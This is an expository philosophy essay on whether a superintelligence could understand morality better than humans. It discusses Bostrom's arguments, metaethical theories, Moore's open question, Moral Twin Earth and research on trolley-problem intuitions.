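# Could a superintelligence understand morality better than humans do?

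## The claim and the ideas needed to judge it

A superintelligence is a hypothetical mind that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every cognitive field. Since the early 2000s, philosophers have asked whether such a mind could understand morality better than people do. The question belongs partly to the study of artificial intelligence (AI) and partly to metaethics, the branch of philosophy that studies what moral claims mean, whether any are true and how anyone could know them.

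The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined superintelligence and gave the best-known affirmative answer in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003). His definition doesn't specify what the mind is made of, so it could be a digital computer, a network of computers or cultured brain tissue. The definition rules out Deep Blue, the program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, because it was clever only at chess. It also rules out companies and the scientific community. They achieve things no single person could, but they are too loosely joined to count as one intellect, and they do many things worse than a single person does. The scientific community can't hold a conversation, for example.

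No machine met this definition in late 2026. In *Meta-ethics and AI*, Lu (2026) classed large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, as rudimentary forms of general AI. The models that followed that year were stronger, especially in mathematics and programming, but still fell short of surpassing the best people in nearly every field.

### Bostrom's argument

In 2003, Bostrom wrote that a superintelligence could do ethics better than human thinkers "to the extent that ethics is a cognitive pursuit". He meant that some ethical questions may have correct answers that a thinker can reach by reasoning and weighing evidence, and that a superintelligence could answer those questions more accurately than people can. He made the same claim about policy and long-term planning, where the task is to work out which measures lead to which results. He also suggested that people who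 are unsure how to value a possible outcome could ask the superintelligence to estimate how they would have valued it after thinking for a very long time, with more memory and better intelligence.

The words "to the extent that" allow for degrees. When people argue over whether eating meat is wrong, they disagree in part about whether fish feel pain, how much animals suffer on a given kind of farm, and what would happen to farmers and the climate if demand for meat fell. A superintelligence would presumably answer all of these questions better than people do, whatever ethics turns out to be. The controversial part of Bostrom's claim is about the disagreements that remain once everyone agrees on such facts.

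Bostrom (2014) returned to the subject in *Superintelligence*, arguing that people may be wrong about morality, about what is good for them, and even about what they want. No ethical theory has the support of a majority of philosophers, so most philosophers must be mistaken. Sixteenth-century Parisians burned cats for entertainment, and about 150 years ago law and custom fully supported slavery in the American South. Bostrom thought it very likely that people today also hold some grave moral misconception, and that building present convictions into a powerful machine would risk making the mistake permanent. He proposed leaving much of the thinking to the superintelligence instead.

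The book also widened the claim by suggesting that people may have a poor grasp of the concept of moral rightness itself, and that a superintelligence might analyse it better than they can. According to a summary of the chapter on the blog Productivity Readers (2020), a machine with a general ability to understand natural language could use it to work out what people mean by "morally right". This is one part of Bostrom's moral rightness proposal. As the mathematician Olle Häggström describes the proposal in *Superintelligence odds and ends II* (2014), the machine would find out what is objectively right and adopt it as its own values.

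Bostrom's inference from disagreement to error takes a side in metaethics, because it assumes that ethical theories can be correct. Suppose instead that a philosopher who calls meat-eating wrong is expressing disapproval, and a colleague who contradicts her is expressing a lack of disapproval. They disagree, but neither is mistaken, so counting the philosophers on each side wouldn't show how many are in error.

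Laid out in steps, with its assumptions in the open, the argument is this:

1. Moral claims can be true or false.
2. Some moral claims are true.
3. Reasoning and evidence can lead a thinker to these truths.
4. A superintelligence would be better at that reasoning than people are.
5. So a superintelligence could know more moral truths than people do.

The conclusion also assumes that people have not already found everything there is to find about morality, which is easy to grant. A superintelligence could not play noughts and crosses better than a careful adult, for example, because a careful adult never loses. Bostrom uses his examples from history to argue that ethics still has room for improvement.

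### Three abilities

"Understanding morality" can refer to three different abilities, and a mind might have one of them without the others.

One part of understanding morality is knowing what moral words mean. Someone who says that eating meat is wrong may be claiming that it does more harm than good, that it violates a right, or that God forbids it. They may also be expressing revulsion without claiming anything. We need to know which they mean to know what question we are trying to answer. In *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom and Yudkowsky use chess to explain why this matters. Deep Blue's programmers could not play as well as it did, but they could build it because they could say exactly what counts as winning. To build a machine more ethical than themselves, people would likewise have to describe the ethical question well, even if they could not answer it. Nobody has yet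 described "which acts are wrong?" as precisely as the rules of chess describe checkmate.

Knowing which moral claims are true is a further ability, beyond understanding what moral words mean. A person can understand "there is life on Europa" without knowing whether it is true. Similarly, a mind might have a full account of what "wrong" means and still not know whether eating meat is wrong. The numbered argument is about knowing which moral claims are true, and the 2014 addition is about what the words mean.

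Another question is whether knowing what is right motivates a person to do it. Many people say that eating meat is wrong but still eat it. Moral internalists think that anyone who sincerely judges an act wrong must have at least some motivation to avoid it, so these people either feel some reluctance or don't really mean what they say. Externalists think that a person can sincerely make the judgement and feel no reluctance at all.

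From the start, Bostrom separated a superintelligence's motives from its intelligence. In his 2003 paper, he wrote that its designers would have to specify its motives, and that it seemed perfectly possible for its only goal to be making as many paperclips as it could. He later generalised this into the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. So even if every premise of his argument about moral thinking is true, a superintelligence that could find out whether eating meat is wrong might not care about the answer.

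### What moral claims might be

Metaethics has traditionally studied the first two premises, that moral claims can be true or false and that some are true. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, neither side in its disputes can make its case quickly, because each must first establish what ordinary moral talk commits people to and then show that those commitments can, or cannot, be defended. If they cannot, people who take morality seriously may lose the sense that it matters.

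*Cognitivism* is the view that moral claims can be true or false, like claims in physics or medicine. For a cognitivist, "eating meat is wrong" attributes the property of wrongness to eating meat, and is true if eating meat has that property.

*Noncognitivists* deny this. Emotivists, for example, think that "Eating meat is wrong" expresses a feeling, much as a groan does, while other noncognitivists think it is a disguised command, "Do not eat meat." Noncognitivism seems to rule out the first premise, but Lu notes two complications. Some noncognitivists have developed a logic on which moral attitudes can be consistent or inconsistent with one another, and others, known as quasi-realists, allow that moral sentences are true in a minimal sense. On such views, a superintelligence could still do useful work. For example, if a man disapproves of all needless cruelty but buys the cheapest chicken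 he can find, it could show him that his attitudes are inconsistent. It is much less clear that it could discover which of several consistent sets of attitudes is correct.

*Moral realism*, as most philosophers use the term, is the view that some moral claims are true independently of what anyone thinks of them. A realist would say that if eating meat is wrong, it was wrong even among people who never doubted that it was acceptable. In his Princeton dissertation, the psychologist and philosopher Joshua Greene (2002) uses the term more broadly, for the view that some first-order moral claims are true. These are claims such as "eating meat is wrong", as opposed to claims about moral language. He argues that none of them are true. Under either definition, realists accept the first two premises, but they may still doubt that anyone can discover the moral truths.

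Realists disagree about what kind of fact a moral fact is. *Naturalists* think moral facts are facts of the kind that the sciences study, such as facts about suffering, health or social cooperation. If wrongness is simply the causing of avoidable suffering, then biologists and economists could in principle establish whether eating meat is wrong, and a superintelligence would have an obvious advantage. Naturalism is the metaethical view most favourable to Bostrom's conclusion. Lu thinks it also has an appeal for engineers, because they could program a machine to track measurable signs of well-being, but warns that such a machine might miss part of what people mean by "good".

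*Non-naturalists* agree that there are moral facts but deny that they are facts of this scientific kind. They usually argue from what people have in mind when they use moral words. Someone who says that it is right to keep a promise need not be thinking about the total consequences of keeping it, and someone who knows exactly how much suffering went into producing a steak can still sensibly ask whether eating it was wrong. On this view, moral knowledge comes from reflection or intuition, roughly as mathematical knowledge does. Greater intelligence might therefore help a great deal, as it does in mathematics, while extra data about farms would help less.

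*Constructivism* is the view that moral truths exist because some procedure of thought or agreement produces them. In one version, an act is wrong if it breaks rules that free and reasonable people would accept under fair conditions. To find out whether eating meat is wrong, we would work out what the procedure would yield, and a superintelligence might well do that better than human philosophers. Constructivists who require agreement among actual people would give it a smaller role.

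*Relativism* is the view that the truth of every moral claim varies with the culture or the individual, so none is true for everyone. "Eating meat is wrong" could then be true among Jains and false among Argentine ranchers. A superintelligence could know better than anyone what each moral outlook implies, including implications its adherents have missed. But it could not tell the Jain and the rancher which of them is right, because on this view that question has no answer.

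*Error theory* accepts the cognitivist view that moral claims are attempts to state facts, but holds that there are no moral facts. On this theory, "eating meat is wrong" and "people have a moral right to eat meat" are both false. The Australian philosopher J. L. Mackie, whose argument Lu summarises, found objective moral properties too strange to believe in. They would have to motivate people by themselves, unlike anything else in nature, and people would need a special faculty to detect them. If Mackie was right, the second premise is false. A superintelligence might be the first to prove that there are no moral truths, but it could not know more of them than people do.

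### From "is" to "ought"

The premise that reasoning and evidence can lead to moral truths faces a difficulty raised by the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher David Hume. He remarked that writers on morals move from statements about what is the case to statements about what ought to be the case without explaining the step. For example, pigs feel pain, farming causes them a great deal of it, and most people could live in good health without pork. These three statements do not imply that eating pork is wrong unless we add another premise, such as "it is wrong to cause pain that one could easily avoid causing", and that premise is already a moral one.

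A superintelligence could know every fact about pigs, brains and nutrition and still need a moral premise to reach a moral conclusion. Hume's gap between "is" and "ought" concerns only deduction, however, and a thinker may have other ways to arrive at a moral premise. Naturalists add that two words can refer to the same thing even if neither can be deduced from the other. Water is H2O, although no one could have derived "this is H2O" from the everyday meaning of "this is water". Other critics object that the same gap would separate "is" from "owes" or "needs", yet people still know what they owe the grocer.

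In later notes on metaethics, Bostrom does not take the distinction between the descriptive and the normative for granted. He begins with how norms might have arisen. In his account, a person builds an internal model that predicts when an act would make someone else angry. The model then has to cover the anger of the other person's friends, and in time the group agrees on norms, openly or tacitly. This is plausible enough as an account of origins, but someone could accept all of it and still wonder whether a group that has agreed on eating meat is right to eat it.

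### Would a superintelligence be better at the reasoning?

The remaining premise, that a superintelligence would be better than people at moral reasoning, may seem the safest of the four. In *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?*, the philosopher Leonard Dung (2024) gives the usual argument for it. Other things being equal, we expect a smarter person to reason better, learn faster and know more, and there seems to be no reason to exclude moral reasoning and moral knowledge. He cites the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's observation that very few of the great scientists and intellectuals of the twentieth century supported Nazi Germany, with the physicist Werner Heisenberg as perhaps the most striking exception. This is weak evidence, because many leading scientists were themselves targets of the regime, and a refusal to support it could come from fear, loyalty or background as easily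 as from moral insight.

Lu gives more specific reasons. People are swayed by how a moral problem is worded, look for evidence that confirms what they already think, and cannot compare the implications of many ethical theories at once. They reflect on their principles only occasionally, have little access to the processes that produced their judgements, and resist changing a moral framework once they have adopted it. A superintelligence could correct for such biases, compare the theories fully and record every step of its reasoning. If people excuse meat-eating mostly because they grew up with it, a mind without that attachment to the status quo might judge it more fairly.

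This is somewhat circular, however, because Lu counts morality among the cognitive tasks and defines a superintelligence as a system that outperforms every human at such tasks. Bostrom's definition has a milder form of the same problem, since it lists "general wisdom" among the things at which a superintelligence excels, and wisdom may include good moral judgement. Testing the premise fairly requires defining intelligence more narrowly, say as skill at science, mathematics and planning, and then asking whether that skill carries over to ethics. Bostrom also gave a reason for caution here, writing that artificial minds may easily avoid some human biases and yet be prone to mistakes that not even the most hapless human would make.

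The legal scholar Sylvie Delacroix (2018), in *Taking Turing by surprise?*, doubts that better cognition is the right thing to look for. She argues that people mostly act on moral habits, and revise them when something surprises them deeply enough to disturb their picture of the world, as meeting a very different person can. Someone who visits a slaughterhouse and never eats meat again has changed in this way. Habits are anchored in the body, which is why breaking one can feel like bereavement. A machine without such habits would change its moral outlook by cognition alone, and Delacroix expects that its views would move away from human ones until humans and the machine could no longer understand each other.

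Her argument gives good reason to expect human and machine ethics to differ. It does not show that the machine would be the one that is wrong, since a mind can reach a truth by an unfamiliar route. But if the shock of the slaughterhouse reveals something about eating meat that no description can convey, then the machine could not reach part of the moral truth through reasoning and evidence, as Bostrom understood them.

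## Whether people know what their own moral words mean

Bostrom suggested that a superintelligence might analyse the concept of moral rightness better than people can. He was assuming that people can use the word "right" without fully knowing what it means. People often use a word well without being able to say what it means, even though a word has only the meaning its speakers give it.

Sometimes a speaker follows a rule that she can't state. Most English speakers use "must" both for rules ("you must be home by ten") and for conclusions ("she must be home by now"), and few could say what the two uses have in common. In other cases speakers don't know enough about the world, as when people talked about water for thousands of years before chemists found that it is H2O. An interpreter would study the speakers to find the rule for "must", but it would have to study water itself to find out what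 water is.

The classical theory of concepts, which Laskowski and Finlay trace back to Plato in *Conceptual Analysis in Metaethics*, implies that such discoveries should be impossible. It holds that anyone who has a concept grasps its definition and can bring it to mind by reflecting. But then a correct definition could never tell them anything new, and some definitions plainly do. Philosophers call this the paradox of analysis. One response is that having a concept only makes it possible to find the definition, perhaps with great skill and effort.

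Linguists already discover meanings that speakers can't state. They collect people's reactions to individual sentences and infer the meaning that best explains them. Laskowski and Finlay credit this method with great progress on words like "ought" and "must" since the 1970s. A superintelligence could presumably apply it to far more sentences and speakers. Its success with "right" would depend on whether the word has a single meaning.

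### The falling tree

Luke Muehlhauser doubted that there is, and argued his case in a series of posts on the discussion forum LessWrong. In one of them, *Conceptual Analysis and Moral Theory*, Albert and Barry argue over whether a tree that falls in an empty forest makes a sound. Albert thinks it does, because every tree he has heard fall made one, and he doesn't believe the world changes when he isn't looking. Barry asks how anything can be a sound if nobody hears it. They agree on everything that happens in the forest, where the air vibrates but no brain has an auditory experience. They disagree because Albert uses "sound" to mean the vibrations and Barry uses it to mean the experience.

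Muehlhauser concludes in *Pluralistic Moral Reductionism* that nobody needs to establish which definition is correct. Albert and Barry can drop the word "sound", ask about vibrations and experiences separately, and get a clear answer to each question. A definition can still fail if it refers to something that doesn't exist, such as a definition of sounds as messenger fairies flying through the ether.

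Muehlhauser then treats moral words the same way, through imagined exchanges with well-known thinkers. The neuroscientist Sam Harris asks whether religious totalitarianism or the Northern European welfare state is better, by which he means tending to maximise the well-being of conscious creatures. Muehlhauser replies that the evidence favours the welfare state on that definition. The philosopher Peter Railton asks whether capitalism is the best economic system, by which he means, roughly, the one that a fully informed and rational agent would approve of if it counted everyone's interests equally. Muehlhauser thinks the evidence suggests that capitalism would fail this test. The theologian Bill Craig asks whether we ought to give half our income to efficient charities, and by "ought" he means that a just and loving God approves. Muehlhauser does not believe in God, so he gives Craig the same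 answer he gave the believer in fairies.

Muehlhauser's pluralism is the claim that moral words have several legitimate meanings, none of which is the one true meaning. If this is right, a superintelligence could still work out which institutions do most for well-being, or what Railton's ideal agent would approve of, which is far beyond what anyone can calculate today. It could also point out that two people are using "fair" in different senses, or that a definition refers to nothing. But it could not discover whether Harris or Railton has the right definition of morality, because there would be no such fact.

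The comparison with sound has a weakness. Once Albert and Barry have separated vibrations from experiences, they have nothing left to argue about. But Harris and a devout neighbour might agree that legalising assisted dying would increase well-being and that scripture forbids it, and still vote on opposite sides. In *A Defense of Naive Metaethics*, a reply to Muehlhauser on the same forum, Will Sawin objects that calling this a difference over definitions hides a disagreement about what matters.

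The computer engineer Wei Dai raised another difficulty in the discussion below Sawin's essay. People could settle the argument about sound only because somebody had already understood that vibrations and experiences are separate things. Before that, anyone asked to define "sound" would have given a confused answer. Wei Dai thinks people are still at that stage with "morally good", so it is too early to ask them for definitions.

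### Austere and empathic metaethics

Muehlhauser calls his method so far *austere metaethics*, and regards it as a way to clear up confusion before the more important work begins. Suppose a woman called Alex asks whether it is right to buy cheap chicken. The austere metaethicist first asks what she means by "right". He can give her one answer if she means whatever causes the least suffering, and another if she means whatever her religion permits. Alex says she isn't sure what she means, and asks how she is supposed to do what is right in that case. He can't help her further, because in his view she has not yet asked a coherent question.

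The *empathic metaethicist* would continue by offering to help Alex find out what she means by studying the thinking that led her to ask. Once they understand her question, they can answer it.

Muehlhauser thinks moral words deserve this effort, unlike a word such as "sound", because they are about what we want, and we often don't know what that is. If someone rebuilt the world to fit our current best guess, we probably wouldn't get what we really want.

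The two methods also define a sentence's meaning differently. As Muehlhauser explained to Wei Dai, the austere metaethicist accepts the speaker's own account of what would make the sentence true. The empathic metaethicist looks for the conditions that a full analysis of the speaker's thinking would reveal, even if the speaker can't see them. Consider a man who says that murder is wrong and, when asked, says he means that Yahweh forbids it. On the austere method, his claim is false if there is no Yahweh. Wei Dai objected that this is not what the man's sentence means, even if Yahweh's command is his reason for believing it. The objection has some force, because many people who lose their faith go on saying that murder is wrong and don't think they have started talking about something else.

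If people can be this wrong about what they mean, a superintelligence could understand their moral words better than they do. But Wei Dai also doubted that a full analysis of someone's thinking would always reveal what would make their moral statements true. Eliza, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, could have printed "murder is wrong", and no study of its code would show what would make the sentence true. Human thinking responds to facts in ways that Eliza's code did not, so the doubt is weaker for people. Muehlhauser nevertheless agreed that it was an open research question whether the analysis could be done. Years later, in *Quick thoughts on empathic metaethics*, he wrote that he had never got around to the posts meant to explain the method, and he only summarized how he might apply it to himself.

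### Moore's open question

In 1903, the English philosopher G. E. Moore published the best-known argument against defining moral words. Anyone who understands the question "Is pleasure pleasant?" knows the answer is yes. Moore called a question like this closed. "Is pleasure good?" is open, because someone can understand it and still doubt the answer, as many philosophers have. So "good" can't mean the same as "pleasant". Moore thought longer definitions, such as "what we desire to desire", fail in the same way.

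Laskowski and Finlay set out the argument in steps, which in simpler words are these:

1. If a description is a correct definition of "good", nobody who understands "good" can doubt that whatever fits the description is good.
2. For every description, someone who understands "good" can doubt this.
3. So no description is a correct definition of "good".
4. So the concept of good is simple, with no parts to analyse.
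5. So goodness itself is a simple property.

If Moore was right that "good" cannot be defined, a superintelligence could not define it either. It might still be better than people at seeing which things are good.

Philosophers have attacked nearly every step of the argument. The last step doesn't follow, because two concepts can stand for one thing, as "water" and "H2O" do. The claim about every description is based on the few that philosophers have tried. And requiring a correct definition to leave no room for doubt leads to the paradox of analysis, in which no definition can be both correct and informative. Noncognitivists accept that no description defines "good", but only because they think the word doesn't describe anything.

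Moore's conclusion has still held up better than his argument. Tristram McPherson, in *Semantic Challenges to Normative Realism*, observes that convincing and informative definitions of philosophically important concepts are rare, both in ethics and elsewhere.

Muehlhauser adopts the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's explanation for this, which is that when people call something good, they are applying an enormous function, a rule that turns a description of a situation into a verdict. They can see the verdicts but not the function's structure. Any short definition leaves most of the function out, so people sense that something is missing and the question stays open. Similarly, a fluent speaker can tell at once whether an English sentence is well formed, but every short rule for well-formed sentences has exceptions, and no speaker can list them all.

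A superintelligence would have a large advantage if this were true, because it could consider the whole function at once. But people would find its definition hard to check. Suppose the machine printed the full definition, ten thousand pages long. No reader could see at a glance that it was correct, so whether everything that fits it is good would still feel like an open question. Alex could only test the definition on particular cases. Where the result differed from her own judgment, she would have to decide whether she or the machine was wrong.

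Sawin thinks the definition's length is a reason to be suspicious of it. "Should" is a simple word, and he suspects that its supposed definition is long because it lists everything people believe to be important. In that case the ten thousand pages would record Alex's moral beliefs, which could be wrong in a way that a definition can't.

### Whether translation changes the subject

Non-reductionists think that at least one normative concept cannot be translated into other terms. Moore chose "good", though many of his successors prefer "reason", in the sense of something that counts in favour of an act. Non-reductionists find Muehlhauser's answer to Moore unsatisfying. He writes that once he has said what he means by "good", nobody should ask whether something that fits his definition is really good, because he is "not here to debate definitions".

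The non-reductionist doesn't want to debate definitions either. When Harris says that by "good" he means conducive to well-being, she wants to know whether there is reason to promote well-being. She can't ask that if she isn't allowed to use "good", "ought" or "reason". Harris may say many true things about well-being, but she thinks he has changed the subject.

Muehlhauser replies that an "ought" claim must ultimately be about something in physics or logic, or else it refers to nothing. This assumes the reductionism that she denies, and he acknowledges that his austere method would face problems without it. Neither side can persuade the other by pointing to how people talk, so a superintelligence that knew only this could not settle their dispute.

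Sawin defends irreducible "ought" claims by looking at how people make decisions. Muehlhauser had written that he soon loses interest in "ought" claims that are not about the world as it is. Sawin replies that Muehlhauser, like everyone, is interested in what to do. Muehlhauser observes, thinks and decides, and could put each step into words, so Sawin thinks it would be strange for him to lose interest at the last step, "I ought to do this". Sawin also insists that this sentence doesn't mean "I think I ought to do this" or "I would think so if I were smarter". He concedes that it refers to nothing that exists, but reports that this hasn't harmed his reasoning.

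To show that a claim can make sense even if it can't be translated into other terms, Sawin imagines someone who accepts statements about the past but demands that others explain the future without using "will". Nobody can do this, yet nobody concludes that talk of the future is meaningless. The comparison is fair up to a point, but we eventually find out who was right about the future, and nothing similar happens with claims about what we ought to do.

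His next example is an AI that wants to learn what a man called Bob means by "water". If the AI just asked Bob, he might be confused or mix up his words, so it gives him all the time, intelligence and other resources he wants. A substance is water in Bob's language exactly when Bob would call it water under those conditions. This is a good test, but it can't be what "water" means. If it were, Bob would have to decide whether a liquid is water by asking what he would decide, and so on without end. Wei Dai makes a similar point about the trillionth digit of pi. One could find it by predicting what people would say after enough calculation, but "the trillionth digit of pi" doesn't mean "whatever those people would say".

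A superintelligence might therefore answer moral questions correctly without being able to define "right". It would have to predict what people would conclude under ideal conditions, and those conclusions would have to be true. Mathematicians can prove that a method of calculating pi gives the correct digits, but nobody has a comparable proof that people who think for long enough arrive at moral truths.

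Wei Dai also thinks some uses of "ought" may mean nothing. "If you want to stay dry, you ought to take an umbrella" translates easily into a claim about umbrellas and rain. He suggests that one of the hardest to translate is the question of whether he should value the lives of random strangers for their own sake. If that question means nothing, a superintelligence would understand it better than people do by knowing that it has no answer.

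### Moral Twin Earth

Some naturalists accept that "good" can't be defined but deny that it needs to be. According to McPherson, the philosopher Richard Boyd holds roughly that a word refers to whatever kind of thing regulates its use, by tending over time to cause people to apply the word to things of that kind. People called H2O "water" because they kept encountering it, long before anyone knew its chemistry. If some natural property has regulated the use of "good" in the same way, then "good" refers to that property, even if the people who use the word can't say what it is. If Boyd is right, a superintelligence could trace the causes of moral talk and find out what "good" refers to, much as chemists did for water.

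Boyd drew on a thought experiment by Hilary Putnam, in which a planet called Twin Earth is just like ours except that the clear liquid in its lakes is a different chemical, XYZ. Its inhabitants also call this liquid "water". If you say your glass is full of water and your twin there says it isn't, you don't really disagree, because you are talking about H2O and your twin is talking about XYZ.

Horgan and Timmons (1992), in *Troubles for new wave moral semantics*, used a moral version of the Twin Earth story to argue against Boyd. Suppose that the property that regulates the word "good" on Earth is maximising happiness, while on Moral Twin Earth it is maximising happiness within certain absolute limits, such as a ban on breaking promises. Otherwise the two peoples use the word in the same way, to criticise each other and to decide what to do. Now suppose someone breaks a promise and thereby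 makes everyone happier. An Earthling says this was good, and a Twin says it was not.

On Boyd's theory, the Earthling and the Twin are talking about different properties and can both be right, as in the case of water. But most philosophers who consider the story feel that the two disagree. If they do, "good" has the same meaning on both planets, so its meaning can't come from the property that regulates its use.

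Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit have a more elaborate theory, in which moral words get their meaning together, from a network of connections that people find obvious. Some connections link moral words to cases, such as "hurting someone for fun is wrong". Others link moral words to one another, or to motivation, as when people tend to avoid what they judge wrong. "Wrong" then refers to whatever property best fits its place in the network. Because the network is complex, people can fail to see what it implies even after long thought, which would explain why Moore's questions feel open. A superintelligence could map the whole network and work out which property best fits each word's place. But Horgan and Timmons object that the best-fitting property might differ slightly between the two planets. Jackson and Pettit would then also have to say that the Earthling and the Twin are talking past each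 other.

Suppose a superintelligence visits both planets, adopts Boyd's theory, and reports that the Earthling's claim about the broken promise is true in the Earthling's language and that the Twin's claim is true in the Twin's. Everyone would then know exactly what they meant but would still disagree about whether to break promises.

In reply, the naturalists David Copp and David Merli suggest that the two peoples can disagree about what to do even if their words differ in meaning. This explains the feeling of disagreement, but it may mean accepting the noncognitivist view that moral disputes are not fundamentally about facts. In *Return to Moral Twin Earth* (2002), Merli also argues that the story seems convincing only because it leaves so much out. McPherson explains the argument by asking us to imagine that both peoples have completed their moral inquiries. Each has what it considers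 decisive answers to everything the other says, and neither can make sense of the other's reasoning. We might then doubt that they are discussing the same subject. McPherson replies that they would probably also disagree about what counts as a proper inquiry, so the same problem would arise for the word "proper".

Others accept that the Earthling and the Twin don't disagree, and dismiss the intuition that they do as a mistake. *Biting the Bullet on Moral Twin Earth* defends Horgan and Timmons against this reply, and in *Exploring Intuitions on Moral Twin Earth*, Horgan and Timmons answer a critic who calls such intuitions unreliable. The evidence on either side is thin. Wisdom (2021) remarked in *A dose of reality for moral twin earth* that in nearly thirty years of replies, no one had tested the argument's core assumption. The thought experiment raises a serious problem for Boyd and for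 Jackson and Pettit, but a few philosophers' intuitions about it are not enough to refute them.

The philosopher Justin Clarke-Doane thinks the difficulty would remain even if the naturalists were right about meaning. Clarke-Doane (2026), in *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual*, quotes Boyd's answer to the worry about communities with different moral words, which is that each community would still be investigating facts that don't depend on its opinions. Clarke-Doane agrees. But a visitor to Moral Twin Earth who knew what she ought to do in both our sense and the Twins' sense would still have to decide which to follow when the two conflict. Clarke-Doane writes that even "an omniscient semanticist" could not decide this for her by finding out what her words refer to.

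Clarke-Doane argues, using an example from Matti Eklund, that even if one of the two properties is more fundamental in nature, that doesn't settle which one she should follow. Suppose two communities use "tasty" for different foods, and one community's word happens to pick out everything that contains a certain chemical element. That word marks a more natural distinction, but nobody would conclude that the community using it has better taste. Clarke-Doane thinks only a commitment or an intention, not more knowledge, can settle the question of what to do. If he is right, a superintelligence could know exactly what people mean by "ought", and they would still have to decide what to do.

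### When usage leaves the meaning unsettled

On Moral Twin Earth, each community's word refers to a definite property, but a single community's usage might fail to pick out any one property. Laskowski and Finlay see this as a problem for Jackson's theory, because two or more sets of properties might fit the network equally well.

Something like this happened with the word "planet". In 2005, an interpreter who knew everything about how English speakers used the word might still have been unable to say whether Pluto was one. Usage supported both answers, and some of the newly found objects beyond Neptune fit the word about as well as Pluto did. In 2006 the International Astronomical Union adopted a definition that excluded Pluto. The astronomers had good reasons for their choice, but they did not discover what "planet" had meant all along.

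The word "wrong" could be in the same position. Suppose that everything people say about the treatment of animals fits two properties equally well: causing avoidable suffering, and causing avoidable suffering or cutting short a life that would have been worth living. Torturing a dog and keeping hens in pain have both properties. If a farmer gives his chickens a pleasant life and then kills them painlessly, the killing has only the second. Suppose also that people's reactions to this farmer depend on how someone describes him, and that further reflection leads some people to think he acts wrongly and others to think he doesn't. Then no fact about the speakers determines which property "wrong" refers to.

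Jackson could reply that he means the network people would have after moral debate had matured, and by then they might have settled the case of the farmer. But nothing ensures that they would. Boyd could reply that the word refers to whichever property actually regulated its use. That works if the two properties had different effects on what people said in the past. If they nearly always occurred together, we might not be able to tell which one regulated the word's use, even from a complete history of the word.

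The philosopher David Lewis, whom Muehlhauser quotes, thought that when nothing fits the word "value" perfectly, people can say that there are no values or apply the word to something that fits well enough. He thought the choice was mainly a matter of temperament. He compared value with simultaneity. Physicists found that nothing in nature is quite what people had meant by two distant events happening "at the same time", but most went on using the phrase. Two superintelligences could therefore agree on every fact about human speakers, yet one might report that all moral claims are false and the other that many are true.

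Even then, much of morality would remain settled. If every property that fits people's use of "wrong" makes it wrong to torture a dog, a superintelligence can say without reservation that torturing a dog is wrong. But it would have to report that the meaning of "wrong" doesn't settle whether it is wrong to kill a chicken painlessly. Any verdict it gave would be a choice, like the one the astronomers made about Pluto.

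## Reverse-engineering human moral judgement

Alex couldn't say what she meant when she asked whether it was right to buy cheap chicken. Someone doing empathic metaethics would look for her meaning in the thinking that led her to ask. That thinking happens in her brain, so a scientist or a superintelligence could in principle reverse-engineer it, working back from what her brain does to how it works.

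Even if Alex stated her moral principles, applying them could lead to results she would reject. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (Muehlhauser and Helm, 2012) illustrates this with an imaginary all-powerful genie that enforces whatever principles people give it, literally and for ever. If asked to minimise human suffering, the genie might painlessly kill everyone. If asked to maximise pleasure, it might fill the universe with tiny minds that each repeat the same blissful experience. Few people who state these principles would accept the results, so their judgements must depend on more than the principles they can state.

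Finding out what else they depend on would take four steps:

1. Collect judgements about a wide range of cases.
2. Model the processes that produce them, by working out which features of a case people respond to and how they get from those features to a verdict.
3. Separate the person's principles from *error processes*. An error process is anything that makes a moral intuition differ from what the person's principles, or the moral facts, would give.
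4. Use the principles to predict judgements on new cases.

Researchers have got furthest with collecting judgements, which requires many cases and many kinds of people. They can even infer values from what people write online. The literature review in *Growth First, Care Second?* (2026) covers several such studies and a warning that these methods can reproduce the social biases in the text. Modelling the processes behind judgements requires experiments that change one feature of a case at a time. Psychologists have run many of these but still disagree about how moral judgement works. Separating principles from errors requires a standard for what counts as an error, and there isn't one that everyone accepts. Computers can already predict judgements about everyday situations fairly well, but predictions about situations nobody has faced are hard to check.

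### What moral intuitions respond to

Many experiments on moral judgement use trolley cases. A runaway trolley is heading for five people. In one version, you can pull a switch that sends it onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In another, you can stop it only by pushing a heavy man off a footbridge into its path. Acting kills one person and saves five in both versions, but many people who would pull the switch would refuse to push the man.

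Joshua Greene explains the difference with a dual-process theory. On this theory, people judge that pushing the man is wrong because of an automatic emotional reaction, and they judge that five lives are worth more than one through slower, deliberate reasoning. In 2001, he and his colleagues scanned people's brains while they thought about moral dilemmas and non-moral questions. The researchers reported that emotion played a larger part when people judged an act wrong whatever its benefits than when they judged it by its results. Greene later argued that the more emotional intuitions respond to things that don't matter morally, such as whether someone uses their hands or a switch. He would therefore attribute the refusal to push the man to an error process.

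The philosopher Jesse Prinz reads the 2001 results differently. Both kinds of moral judgement came with more activity in emotional areas of the brain than non-moral judgements did. The dilemmas were also all about saving lives, so if the wish to save people is partly an emotion, comparing one dilemma with another would cancel it out.

A 2007 study seemed to support Greene. Patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a brain area important for emotion, could still judge acts by their results, and were more willing than healthy people to push the man. Prinz replies that these patients are highly emotional, and that their best-known symptom is chasing rewards regardless of the consequences. They may push because the thought of saving five people attracts them and the thought of killing one doesn't deter them.

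The philosopher Joshua May (2019), in *Précis of Regard for Reason in the Moral Mind*, questions whether people respond to pushing at all. He points out that in Greene's later experiments, pushing made little difference unless the person pushed intentionally or used the push as a means to an end. When someone pulls the switch, the death on the side track is a by-product, because the five would survive even if that track were empty. On the footbridge, the push is a means to an end, because the man's body stops the trolley. Some researchers had failed to replicate early findings that people care about this distinction, so May and a colleague combined more than 100 studies with over 24,000 participants. They concluded that the effect is real but small.

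The detail matters when looking for the errors. If people learned that they had refused to push the man only because pushing takes muscle, few would defend the refusal. If they refused because they object to using a man as a tool, many would stand by that objection as a principle. Utilitarians, who judge acts only by their results, would call the refusal an error in either case, but May says this assumes what they are trying to prove. We can learn from experiments what an intuition responds to, but not whether it should.

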